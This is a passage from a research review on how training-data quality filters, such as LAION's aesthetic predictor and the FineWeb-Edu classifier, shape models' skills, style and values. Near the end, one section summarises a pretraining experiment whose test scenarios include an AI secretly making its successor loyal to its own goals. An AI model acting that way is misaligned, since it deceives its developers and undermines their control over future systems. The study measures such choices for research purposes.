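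Filters seem to affect political balance less than subject matter. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset examined, by a factor of 1.6 to 6.2. Datasets with different filters, including C4, DCLM and FineWeb, had fairly similar political content overall. This suggests that most of the imbalance existed before filtering, perhaps because left-leaning outlets publish more free text online. However, comparing finished datasets can't rule out that all their filters lean the same way. The result also doesn't contradict the newspaper audit, where schools in Republican areas scored lower, because that audit compared scores by where students lived, not by the opinions they expressed.

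### Does every filter express a language ideology?

Linguists use "language ideology" for a set of beliefs about which ways of speaking and writing are better. The standard variety of a language gets its status mostly from the people who use it, but a common ideology holds that it is naturally clearer and more correct than others. Gururangan and colleagues argue that developers who filter text for quality adopt a language ideology whatever method they use, whether or not they intend to.

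They argue that filtering treats some people's language as if it were more valuable. Somebody has to decide what good text looks like, usually by choosing examples. The examples come from particular people, such as professional journalists and Wikipedia's editors, who are wealthier, more urban and better educated than the public. A classifier gives high scores to text that resembles the examples, so the corpus then contains more writing by people like those who wrote them.

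The first three steps are hard to dispute. No classifier can recognise quality without examples or instructions, and *AboutMe* shows that the topics a filter scores highly closely follow its examples. The argument about whose language counts depends on the last step, and the evidence for that step is mixed. Students from wealthier and more urban areas scored higher, but the regression explained little of the variation and did not control for topic. Occupational prestige had a small effect. Individuals scored higher than organisations, national income made no clear difference, and two filters trained on Wikipedia gave higher scores to text labelled as African American Language than to White Mainstream English.

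The word "every" also makes the claim weaker than it sounds. If any standard counts as an ideology, so does preferring sentences to lists of search terms, which few people would object to. The criticism is stronger when a filter removes coherent writing that its developers never meant to judge, most clearly poetry and plays. A developer who picked news and encyclopedia articles as examples probably had no view on whether a Pulitzer-winning play was worth learning from, but the filter still gave it a low score.

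### The spam reply

Developers can argue that filters mostly remove rubbish, and that any effect on particular groups is a minor side effect. Much of what the filters reject is rubbish. In *AboutMe*, online shops and product listings were among the lowest-scoring sites for many filters. *Fanar* (2025) describes an Arabic language model whose developers found that their earlier filters let through advertisements and pages written to attract search engines. They therefore trained an educational-value classifier with FineWeb-Edu's prompt and removed pages that scored 0 or 1. *Fanar* also shows that simpler filters make mistakes, with the example of a good Arabic article that failed one of C4's rules.

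This defence works best for loose cut-offs. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another dataset built from FineWeb, a minimum educational score of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion of FineWeb's tokens. The usual minimum of 3 therefore removes another 4.1 trillion, all from pages that scored 2, which are somewhat educational but superficial or disorganised. Some of those pages may not be worth training on, but they aren't spam. FineWeb had also been through several rounds of cleaning before the educational scoring.

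Spam can't explain the newspaper results either. Gururangan and colleagues compared student articles with other student articles, and prize-winning books with other books, and the filter still produced large differences by topic and genre. Removing spam is a good reason to have a filter, but it doesn't justify every preference the filter applies to other text.

### Consent and privacy

Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather keep their work out of training corpora, because of copyright or because nobody asked their permission. The writers in the newspaper audit were high-school students, and a graduating student whose profile scored 0.001 may be glad that a language model is unlikely to learn from it.

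Deas and colleagues similarly warn that collecting more African American Language without its speakers' consent could put their privacy at risk, and that models might reproduce a caricature of the dialect if much of the text comes from lyrics and advertisements. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in White Mainstream English. A model may need to learn from the dialect to understand its speakers, even if they don't want it to write in it.

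A quality filter scores text without checking whether the author wants it used, so any protection it gives authors who object is accidental. It can give a newspaper that objects a higher score than a blogger who would be happy to contribute. FineWeb-Edu, for example, contains text from websites that barred Common Crawl's crawler as of August and September 2025, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) tracks how much of the dataset comes from such sites. Some of them may have introduced the ban after Common Crawl had copied their pages. Developers who want to respect such objections have to check for them separately.

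## How one filter reaches many models

Developers can download a dataset that somebody else has filtered, run an existing filter over their own data, or build a new filter from its rubric. A team that downloads the dataset inherits both the filter's preferences and the original cut-off. A team that runs the filter can choose its own cut-off, and a team that uses only the rubric also chooses the judge.

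### From LAION's subsets to video models

The Stable Diffusion team trained the first version of their model on LAION's images scoring at least 5, along with other LAION data. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on LAION's full collection, lists the whole English-captioned set and a high-resolution subset among the project's training data.

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, may have used the same images, but the evidence is weaker. Buschek and Thorp write that Midjourney fine-tuned its model on the subset scoring at least 5, but they give no source. They also mistakenly call this subset of 600 million images the smallest, when the smallest has 625,000. Schuhmann's announcement names Stable Diffusion as a user of the subset but does not mention Midjourney. Without a statement from Midjourney or LAION, the claim remains unconfirmed.

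Developers have used the predictor's scores to choose material for many other projects. The minimum scores in the table come from *Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation* (2023), *aMUSEd* (2024), *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), *HyperLoRA* (2025) and *SpatialVID* (2025).

| | Material | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* | Video for models used in robotics and driving | 3.5 |
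| *Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation* | Clips for a video dataset | 4 |
| *SpatialVID* | Clips for a video dataset | 4 |
| *aMUSEd* | LAION's English-captioned images | 4.5 |
| *HyperLoRA* | Images for a portrait generator | 5.5 |

The lower cut-offs probably have little effect on the mix. In the *Swap Attention* dataset, a minimum of 4 removed only 9.37% of the videos. The Cosmos team at NVIDIA chose 3.5 because looks matter less for a model that has to learn how objects move. A minimum of 5.5 is much stricter, at least for LAION's English-captioned images, most of which scored below 5.

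Other reports, including *HiDream-I1* (2025), *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) and *PAN* (2025), name the predictor but give no cut-off. *HiDream-O1-Image* also used a LAION predictor. It cites a different code repository from the one for the predictor's second version, which suggests that it used the first. If so, a few thousand ratings from Discord users helped select the training data for a 2026 model that comes in a version with more than 200 billion parameters.

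Papers that use the predictor can leave out information about its raters. *PAN* describes it as trained on AVA, the photography-contest dataset. That omits the AI enthusiasts and the logo volunteers, unless the team used a version trained without their ratings.

The predictor learned from still pictures, so it can't judge movement. For video, developers typically score a few frames from each clip and average the results. *Swap Attention* reports that clips from art films scored around 6, while many clips scoring above 6.5 showed people drawing, and attributes this to the predictor's tendency to score paintings above realistic scenes. A strict cut-off could therefore fill a video dataset with footage of people drawing, even though the people who rated the training pictures never asked for it.

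A model can also inherit a filter's effects through its starting weights. The Open-Sora team began with Flux, an image generator with 11 billion parameters, and trained it further on video, so their model started with whatever preferences Flux had learned from its training data.

### Developers who replaced the predictor

Some teams have switched to other aesthetic models, in at least one case because they disagreed with how the predictor rated images. *ContentV* (2025) criticises it for strongly favouring high colour contrast, and its developers trained their own model on video embeddings. *LTX-Video* (2025) uses a new model trained on people's choices of the better-looking image in tens of thousands of pairs. The aesthetic model for *WeLM-Image* was trained on comparisons made by people or by other models, and reflects what the developers call their "internal criteria".

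NVIDIA also switched filters for *Cosmos 3* (2026), scoring images with an in-house model and videos with DOVER, a video-quality model. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, which has a similar name to LAION's predictor but uses a different embedding, SigLIP.

These replacements reduce the influence of LAION's raters, but each new filter still has a rater pool. LAION's ratings are public, so Taylor and colleagues could work out roughly who had supplied them. Outsiders usually can't do the same for a company's in-house model.

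### One rubric in many languages

The FineWeb-Edu filter has spread through its dataset, its classifier and its rubric. Hugging Face trained SmolLM2, a family of small language models, partly on the FineWeb-Edu dataset. NVIDIA included the classifier in NeMo Curator, its toolkit for preparing training data, so other developers can run it on their own English text. NVIDIA also used the rubric to train two similar classifiers on labels from other language models.

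Developers working in other languages have mostly borrowed FineWeb-Edu's rubric. Fanar's developers used the FineWeb-Edu prompt to train an Arabic classifier. Ali and colleagues used the same prompt to filter text in 35 European languages, and Negoiță and colleagues had a language model score Romanian pages on the same scale.

Reusing the prompt may carry over most of the preference, since changing the judge made little difference to the rankings in Ali and colleagues' test. An Arabic or Romanian page then has to meet a standard that a few people at Hugging Face wrote for English pages. A Romanian folk tale, for example, would probably score as poorly as an English short story.

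The results can still differ between languages, as they did for Romanian and English food pages. They also depend on the cut-off. Fanar's developers kept pages that scored 2, while FineWeb-Edu's developers removed them. If Arabic pages score like Hugging Face's English test pages, Fanar's cut-off would keep more than three times as many of them as FineWeb-Edu's would.

To make the standard local, people who know the language's schools and literature would have to decide what counts as educational, and they might reject the focus on schools altogether. Translating the prompt, or running it on translated pages, would not be enough.

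### Training and testing on the same taste

Researchers also use LAION's predictor to grade the output of finished models. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) tests video generators on 16 measures. For one, aesthetic quality, it uses the predictor to score the frames of each generated video. *Memento* (2026) describes a similar measure, which averages the predictor's scores over all the frames and rescales them from 1–10 to 0–1. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) combines the predictor with three other models to assess visual appeal, though at least two of those also use CLIP and may share some of its biases. Taylor and colleagues found a more unusual case, in which researchers judged attacks on image generators partly by the share of generated images that the predictor scored above 6.5.

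If developers use the same predictor to filter their training data and to grade the results, the test will exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a team keeps the top 10% of its images by score, and its model learns to produce images just like them. The average score then rises by 1.76 standard deviations. But in *VIF-Bench*, the correlation between people's ratings of generated images and the predictor's scores was only 0.50. With that correlation and a linear relationship, people's ratings would rise by 0.88 standard deviations, half as much. The rest of the rise in score would come from features that don't improve people's ratings.

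Such a test can also rank models unfairly. A model trained on images the predictor scores highly has an advantage over one trained on images that another group of people prefers, even if viewers in general like both models' output equally.

*Open-Sora 2.0* shows how many roles one predictor can have. The developers used it to filter training clips, and they reported their model's results on VBench, which uses the same predictor to score aesthetic quality. They also experimented with producing several versions of a video early in generation and continuing with the one that scored best on six VBench measures, including aesthetic quality. The predictor could therefore influence what the model learned, which outputs were kept, and how well the model appeared to perform. The developers also had people compare the model's videos with those of other models on 100 prompts, so their case for the model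 did not depend on the predictor alone.

VBench has some protection against this problem. Aesthetic quality is only one of its measures, and Huang and colleagues checked each measure by asking people to compare videos from four models. They report that the automatic scores agreed closely with people's choices. But the scores may not agree as closely for later models whose developers used the same aesthetic predictor to select data or outputs.

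### Repeated training on chosen outputs

A preference can also build up over generations of models. People generate images, keep the ones they like and post them online, where developers collect them to train the next model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) give two examples of datasets that contain such images. LAION-Aesthetics includes AI-generated pictures that passed the predictor, and JourneyDB consists of Midjourney images that users picked for enlargement, usually from a set of four.

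Ferbach and colleagues studied what happens if this cycle repeats. In each round, a model produces *K* random outputs and a user picks one. Each output *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), a number for how much users like it. The chance of picking output *k* is

exp(*r*(*x*<sub>k</sub>)) / [exp(*r*(*x*<sub>1</sub>)) + … + exp(*r*(*x*<sub>K</sub>))]

Users tend to pick outputs with higher rewards. The next model trains on those outputs, and the cycle repeats.

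The main theorem covers training on picked outputs alone. It assumes that:

- users' preferences never change;
- rewards have a maximum, and the original model has some chance of producing outputs that reach it;
- each new model reproduces its training data perfectly.

Under these conditions, the models gradually stop producing anything except the outputs with the highest reward, so even outputs with only slightly lower reward disappear. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep the relative proportions they had in the original model.

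The reason is that each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that increases with its reward. When *K* is very large, the new probability is

*p*<sub>t+1</sub>(*x*) = *p*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)) / (average of exp(*r*) over the model's outputs)

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of exp(*r*) rises in every round by at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × (variance of exp(*r*)) / exp(*r*<sub>max</sub>)

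where *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest reward. The average therefore keeps rising as long as users like some of the model's outputs more than others.

This process is closely related to preference training, which usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In the idealised case where *K* is very large, *t* rounds of selection give exactly the same model as preference training with a penalty of strength 1/*t*, even though nobody gives the model a reward during selection.

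A small example shows the speed. Suppose a model produces landscapes and abstract pictures equally often, and users see two outputs at a time. When the two differ, they pick the landscape 60% of the time. If landscapes make up a share *p* of the outputs in one round, their share in the next is

*p* + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*)

It rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. A mild preference has almost eliminated abstract pictures.

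### What real data changes

Ferbach and colleagues also analysed what happens if developers add the same real data to the training set in every round. The average reward still ends up higher than in the real data, but the model no longer has to collapse onto the favourites. Suppose the real pictures in the example are half landscapes and half abstract. Landscapes settle at 79% of the outputs if real pictures make up 10% of each training set, and at 55% if real pictures make up half.

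The proof guarantees that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if picked outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training set. For users choosing among four images, as on Midjourney, that means less than a quarter. If λ is the ratio of picked outputs to real data, the distance, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most

−log(1 − λ(*K* − 1))

A larger share of picked outputs doesn't necessarily cause a collapse, but this guarantee no longer applies.

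Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of users. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the models produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classes' shares of the output still became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier recognised some classes more easily. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

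The second test is more relevant to data filters, because developers who want only "quality" may still change the mix of subjects. But real filters and users differ from the theory. Midjourney's users, for example, choose among four pictures made from the same prompt, so their choice can favour one way of showing a landscape over another but can't directly favour landscapes over portraits. The choice of subjects depends on the prompts people write and the results they share.

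Applying a fixed cut-off repeatedly has a much weaker effect than repeatedly choosing favourites. If a model trained on images scoring at least 5 reproduced them perfectly, all its outputs would score at least 5, and applying the same cut-off again would change nothing. Keeping the best half of the outputs in each round would leave only about the top thousandth of the original distribution after ten rounds. Raising the cut-off for each new model would also continue the shift.

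The supposedly neutral real data may have been through a filter as well. In one stage of training, the image data for *Cosmos 3* was 60% real images, 36% synthetic images and 4% images with text. The developers selected the synthetic images carefully, but they also required the real ones to pass a strict aesthetic cut-off. Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee would keep a model close to whatever real data its developers supply, including any preference already built into them. (The Cosmos report describes one model's training mix, so it isn't evidence that this cycle has repeated.)

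### When preferences change or users cheat

Later work relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers people who deliberately pick outputs to mislead the next model. In tests on CIFAR-10, adding a limited amount of real data moved the outputs closer to the real distribution but was not enough to defend against the attack.

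Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study what happens when users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without real data, almost any output can become the only one the model still produces, because users come to prefer what they see most. Which output remains depends on how common each was at the start as well as on what people originally liked.

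Wei and colleagues' proof that one output can take over assumes that this output already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces and that users' tastes are already close to it. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a slight early advantage leads to dominance. They also show that a large enough share of real data leads to the same final mix whatever the starting point. That mix depends on the real data, so whoever selects the data has considerable influence over the outcome.

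These papers show how a preference could grow across generations, and small experiments confirm that it can. They don't measure how fast this is happening on the web, where people with different tastes keep adding new material and each developer collects its data differently.

### Undisclosed filters

Nobody outside the companies can say how many current commercial models these filters have influenced. According to Taylor and colleagues, developers have become cautious about revealing their training data, perhaps because of lawsuits and criticism over LAION's collections. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but in 2024 it said only that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was trained on "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly ...".

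That description could fit LAION's predictor, an in-house replacement or a filter with no aesthetic score. Anthropic's reference to "classification" is equally general about how text is filtered. Even a report that names its filter may omit the cut-off, without which no one can calculate how much the filter changed the data.

The reports that name the predictor are a poor sample for estimating its overall use, because they come from developers willing to describe their methods, who may also be more likely to use public tools. Counting them gives a minimum number of users, but not the share of developers who use the predictor. A company could have stopped using it years ago and still train new models on images made by an older model that learned from the predictor's selections.

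## Whether the preference shows in the trained model

A filter's preferences might affect a trained model's skills (the tasks it does well), its style (how its text or pictures come across) or its values (the opinions it expresses and the choices it makes). There is good evidence that the choice of training data changes skills. The best evidence on style comes from pictures that people picked by hand, and the experiments on values changed the data by means other than a quality filter.

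The most informative experiments train several models the same way on different data. Comparing released models is much less useful. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), for example, examines faces generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These models differ in architecture, size and training methods as well as data, so any difference between their faces could have several causes.

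### School tests and everyday reasoning

In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM datasets before training Hugging Face's family of small language models. They trained test models with 1.7 billion parameters and identical settings, each on 350 billion tokens drawn at random from one dataset or from a mixture of the two. The table shows percentage scores.

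| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
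| PIQA (handling physical objects) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school-type questions, and the one trained on DCLM did better on everyday reasoning. Their averages over the six tests were almost the same (51.6 and 51.5), so the choice of dataset affected the models' particular strengths more than their overall performance. Ben Allal and colleagues chose the mixture with 60% FineWeb-Edu because it kept most of the advantages of both.

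The opposite mixture did worse than either dataset alone on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA, although a mixture would normally be expected to score between them. This suggests that the scores are noisy and that differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The gaps of about four points on ARC and CommonsenseQA are more convincing.

The two datasets also differ in how their developers extracted and cleaned the text, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the filters. *Organize the Web* removed this difference by applying both filters to the same pages, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier still lowered scores on HellaSwag.

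### Selecting text for different qualities

A stricter test keeps the pages and the judge the same and changes only what the judge is asked. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-3.5 pairs of texts and asked separately which had the more polished and beautiful style, which had more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which took more expertise to understand. It judged 250,000 pairs on each question.

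A smaller model then learned to give each text a score *s* for each quality, so that the chance of the judge preferring text B to text A was

1 / (1 + exp(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>))

The researchers used these scores to select 30 billion tokens at a time from a corpus of 260 billion, keeping the proportions of sources such as books and web pages the same. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table shows the results for models trained on the highest-scoring texts. Each column gives the average percentage score on several tests.

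| Texts selected for | Reading comprehension | Common sense | World knowledge | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 50.9 | 55.0 | 14.9 | 44.9 |
| Writing style | 49.3 | 53.3 | 13.5 | 43.4 |
| Facts and trivia | 54.3 | 51.7 | 15.5 | 45.8 |
| Educational value | 54.7 | 54.9 | 14.4 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 52.8 | 48.7 | 14.3 | 43.9 |

Selecting the most demanding texts improved reading comprehension but lowered performance on common sense by more than six points. In a control experiment that selected the least demanding texts, all three common-sense scores rose. So a filter's criterion can improve one skill while weakening another, even when one language model makes all the judgments.

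Taking only the top-scoring texts caused most of the damage. The researchers also tried drawing texts at random with probability proportional to exp(*s*/2), which favours high scores but still admits many lower ones. With this method, models trained on texts selected by any of the four criteria matched or beat those trained on random text on common sense, and the average for required expertise rose from 43.9 to 46.0. The average for educational value stayed at 46.7, about the same as training on 50% more random text.

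That advantage lasted through some further training. After the researchers tuned the models on 10,000 example conversations, GPT-4 rated the educational-value model's answers better than the random-text model's 57.3% of the time. No other criterion gave a clear win. But this was very light tuning by commercial standards, and the models were small.

### Familiar words

One reason a filter improves some test scores may be that the text it keeps uses the same words as the tests. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured this overlap with a quantity called unigram cross-entropy:

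−Σ *Q*(*w*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*w*)

Here *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of all the words in the test, *P*(*w*) is its share of the training corpus, and the sum covers every word in the test. The result is lower when the test's common words are also common in the corpus. If "photosynthesis" makes up one in a thousand words of a science test, it adds about 0.010 bits to the total when it is equally common in the corpus, and about 0.017 bits when it is a hundred times rarer there.

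Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.4 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each from C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. On each of the eight tests they compare at this size, the corpus with the vocabulary closest to the test's gave the best score and the most distant gave the worst. FineWeb-Edu came first on the science tests, DCLM on two tests about everyday situations, and C4, which is filtered with hand-written rules, on HellaSwag and PIQA.

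These datasets differ in more than vocabulary, so the researchers also changed the vocabulary within a single dataset. They kept the 20% of DCLM documents that brought its word frequencies closest to those of seven tests. This raised a smaller model's average on those tests by about four points, while its average on four other tests changed much less. Most of the gain remained after they removed documents that overlapped with the test questions, so leaked questions can't be the main cause.

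An educational filter may therefore raise scores on school questions partly by making their vocabulary more familiar. Familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation, since word shares didn't predict scores on grammar or arithmetic tests. Despite its title, the paper reports test accuracy, not how the models write. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether the effect survives post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

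### Landmarks and household objects

Image filters can affect what a model learns about the world. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping only images with English captions. Their filter was a rule rather than a learned preference, but learned filters can select data in a similar way. CLIP similarity scores favour English captions, and *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) notes that filtering often disproportionately favours English data when the filtering model has an English bias.

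Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP models, which match images with text in much the same way as CLIP, on 10 billion image-caption pairs. They trained some models only on English captions and others on captions in all languages, machine-translated into English so that language would not put those models at a disadvantage. They trained three models of each kind to check that differences between the two kinds weren't due to chance.

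| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five non-western languages | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, mostly western photographs | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Matching western photographs to captions | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. It recognised household items in 62.4% of pictures from the richest homes but only 29.9% of those from the poorest. Training on all the captions, not just the English ones, narrowed that gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have concluded that the English filter helped.

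The main results held when the researchers also applied a learned similarity filter that removed about 60% of the data. They had trained that filter on worldwide data, so it was less likely than CLIP to penalise pictures from outside the West.

Later training could undo much of the difference. When the English-only model spent the last third of its training on worldwide data, its landmark score rose to 49.2%, almost as high as that of the model trained on worldwide data throughout. A model trained on worldwide data but switched to English captions for the last sixth of its training scored only 45.9%. The data used last had a disproportionate effect, which matters for image generators because their developers often use the strictest aesthetic cut-offs in the final stages.

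### Two thousand photographs

Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Meta gave the clearest demonstration that selected data can change a model's style. In *Emu*, they pretrained an image generator on 1.1 billion captioned pictures and then tuned it on 2,000 that people had chosen for their beauty.

Automatic filters, including an aesthetic score and signals such as the number of likes, first cut a pool of billions of images to 200,000. Annotators with general training reduced these to 20,000. Specialists who understood the principles of photography then picked the final 2,000. Their guidelines were to look for balanced composition, dynamic lighting, vibrant colours and strong contrast, and to avoid pictures dominated by a single colour. These criteria would have counted against a moody black-and-white photograph. The specialists also had to consider whether a picture was among the best they had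 ever seen of its subject.

The tuning ran for at most 15,000 steps with 64 pictures in each, so it could have used each picture up to 480 times. Dai and colleagues then had five annotators compare each pair of images, one generated before tuning and one after. On a standard set of prompts, the annotators found the tuned model's image more appealing 82.9% of the time and the original's 15.4%, with the rest ties. On prompts based on what people typically ask image generators for, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%. Sketches and cartoons also improved, although the guidelines were written for photographs.

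Tuning on just 100 pictures had a large effect. Before tuning, the model beat SDXL, a leading public image generator at the time, in 24.8% of comparisons. Tuning on a random 100 of the chosen pictures raised this to 60.3%, and using all 2,000 raised it to 67.0%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model could already produce beautiful images, and that tuning restricted its output so that it produced them more consistently.

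A small group's taste can therefore change the look of almost everything a model produces, if developers apply it at the end of training. But *Emu* doesn't test a learned filter, which would mostly score pictures that nobody has judged. People looked at every picture in the final set. The published comparisons also vary the number of pictures but not the taste of the people who picked them. Without a version tuned on another group's favourites, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from these specialists' particular preferences and how much from sharp, well-lit pictures that almost anyone would like. The developers also wrote new captions for the 2,000 pictures, which may explain why the tuned model followed prompts better.

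There is less evidence on writing style. *QuRating* trained a model on the most polished and beautiful texts, but tested its skills and the general quality of its answers, not whether its own writing was more polished.

### The look of generated people

Image generators tend to produce attractive people even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 generators simple prompts for people of various occupations and backgrounds, and 550 American adults rated a sample of the images. For each of the 23 generators with enough images to compare, raters found the faces more attractive on average than photographs of real people. The gap ranged from 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

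Alvero and colleagues say their audit can't separate the effect of aesthetic filtering, an obvious possible cause, from the effects of changes in architecture, other training data or preference tuning. Preference tuning trains a generator to produce images that score well with a reward model, which predicts people's choices between images.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) offers some evidence against the LAION predictor as the main cause. The researchers altered 100 faces one feature at a time and measured how the scores changed. For four of five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the feature that correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. For the LAION predictor, attractiveness was not among the top five features. Its scores correlated most strongly with blond hair,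 a pointed nose and earrings, at 0.34 to 0.37.

Mannering and colleagues see no clear pattern in the LAION results. Still, four of the five features with the strongest correlations were blond hair, earrings, arched eyebrows and the absence of a moustache, all more common in pictures of women. That would fit the finding by Taylor and colleagues that a strict cut-off favours captions mentioning women, but the evidence is weak because it comes from small edits to 100 celebrity faces.

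When Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one of the reward models, its faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. They also used a reward model to steer another generator, PixArt-α, as it responded to a request for an unattractive face. The average attractiveness of its faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising images with two reward models turned varied subjects into White ones. In both studies, the researchers compared outputs with and without the reward model. None of these sources reports a comparable experiment for aesthetic data filters, in which researchers train one generator with the filter and another without it, then compare the people they produce.

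### How an AI assistant behaves

A model's values are harder to measure, and post-training usually aims to change them. The best controlled evidence that pretraining data still matters comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compared four 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained on the same web text except for material about AI.

One model learned from the unmodified text. For a second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of documents. For a third, they added documents about AI systems behaving badly, and for a fourth, documents about AI systems behaving well. Other language models wrote the added documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens.

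Each test question described a situation and offered the model two actions. In one question, the model had to design its own successor and could either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered situations similar to those in one set of questions but not the other. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

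| Text about AI | Questions similar to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one trained on added good behaviour did so 9% of the time. The gap between them had been 36 points before post-training and was 25 points afterwards, so roughly 70% of it remained. (The instruction was new, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable.)

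Post-training shrank the differences between the models and reversed one of them. Afterwards, the model trained on added bad behaviour chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. Knowing which way a change in the data pushed the pretrained model was therefore not enough to predict how the finished assistant would behave. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

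These results have limits even as evidence about pretraining in general. The researchers trained only one model per condition and tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world. Safety examples made up only a small part of the post-training data and dealt mainly with misuse and toxicity. Examples aimed at deception or power-seeking might have removed more of the difference between the models.

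The experiment also does not show that quality filters change values, because most of the pretraining text in all four models came from DCLM and had passed the same learned filter. A filter that removed a lot of science fiction or technology news might shift a model's behaviour by changing the text about AI in its training data, but the study did not test this.

### How far later training overrides opinions

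Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closest to changing whose judgment a model learns from. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then trained models on eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's majority answers, and measured how strongly each model sided with that group:

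agreement = *n*<sub>1</sub> / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>)

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means it favoured neither.

When the models directly answered reworded versions of their training questions, they exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. On new questions, their opinions still moved towards the larger group, but less strongly, and the shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. Letting the models reason before answering mostly removed the exaggeration, though they still leaned towards the larger group.

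Liu and colleagues then tried to remove these opinions. They started with eleven versions of one model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The result depended on the training method:

- With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, a roughly balanced set of answers brought every version back to neutral.
- With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, a balanced set left each version close to where it had started. Strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of answers from the other side.
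- Some sequences that included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, could not bring certain versions back to neutral with any mixture.

So how much post-training overrides earlier training depends on the method. Training on direct examples of the desired opinion can replace an existing one quite easily, but training on comparisons may leave much of it in place. However, Liu and colleagues had taught the models the existing opinions during post-training, so the results may not apply to habits learned from trillions of tokens of web text.

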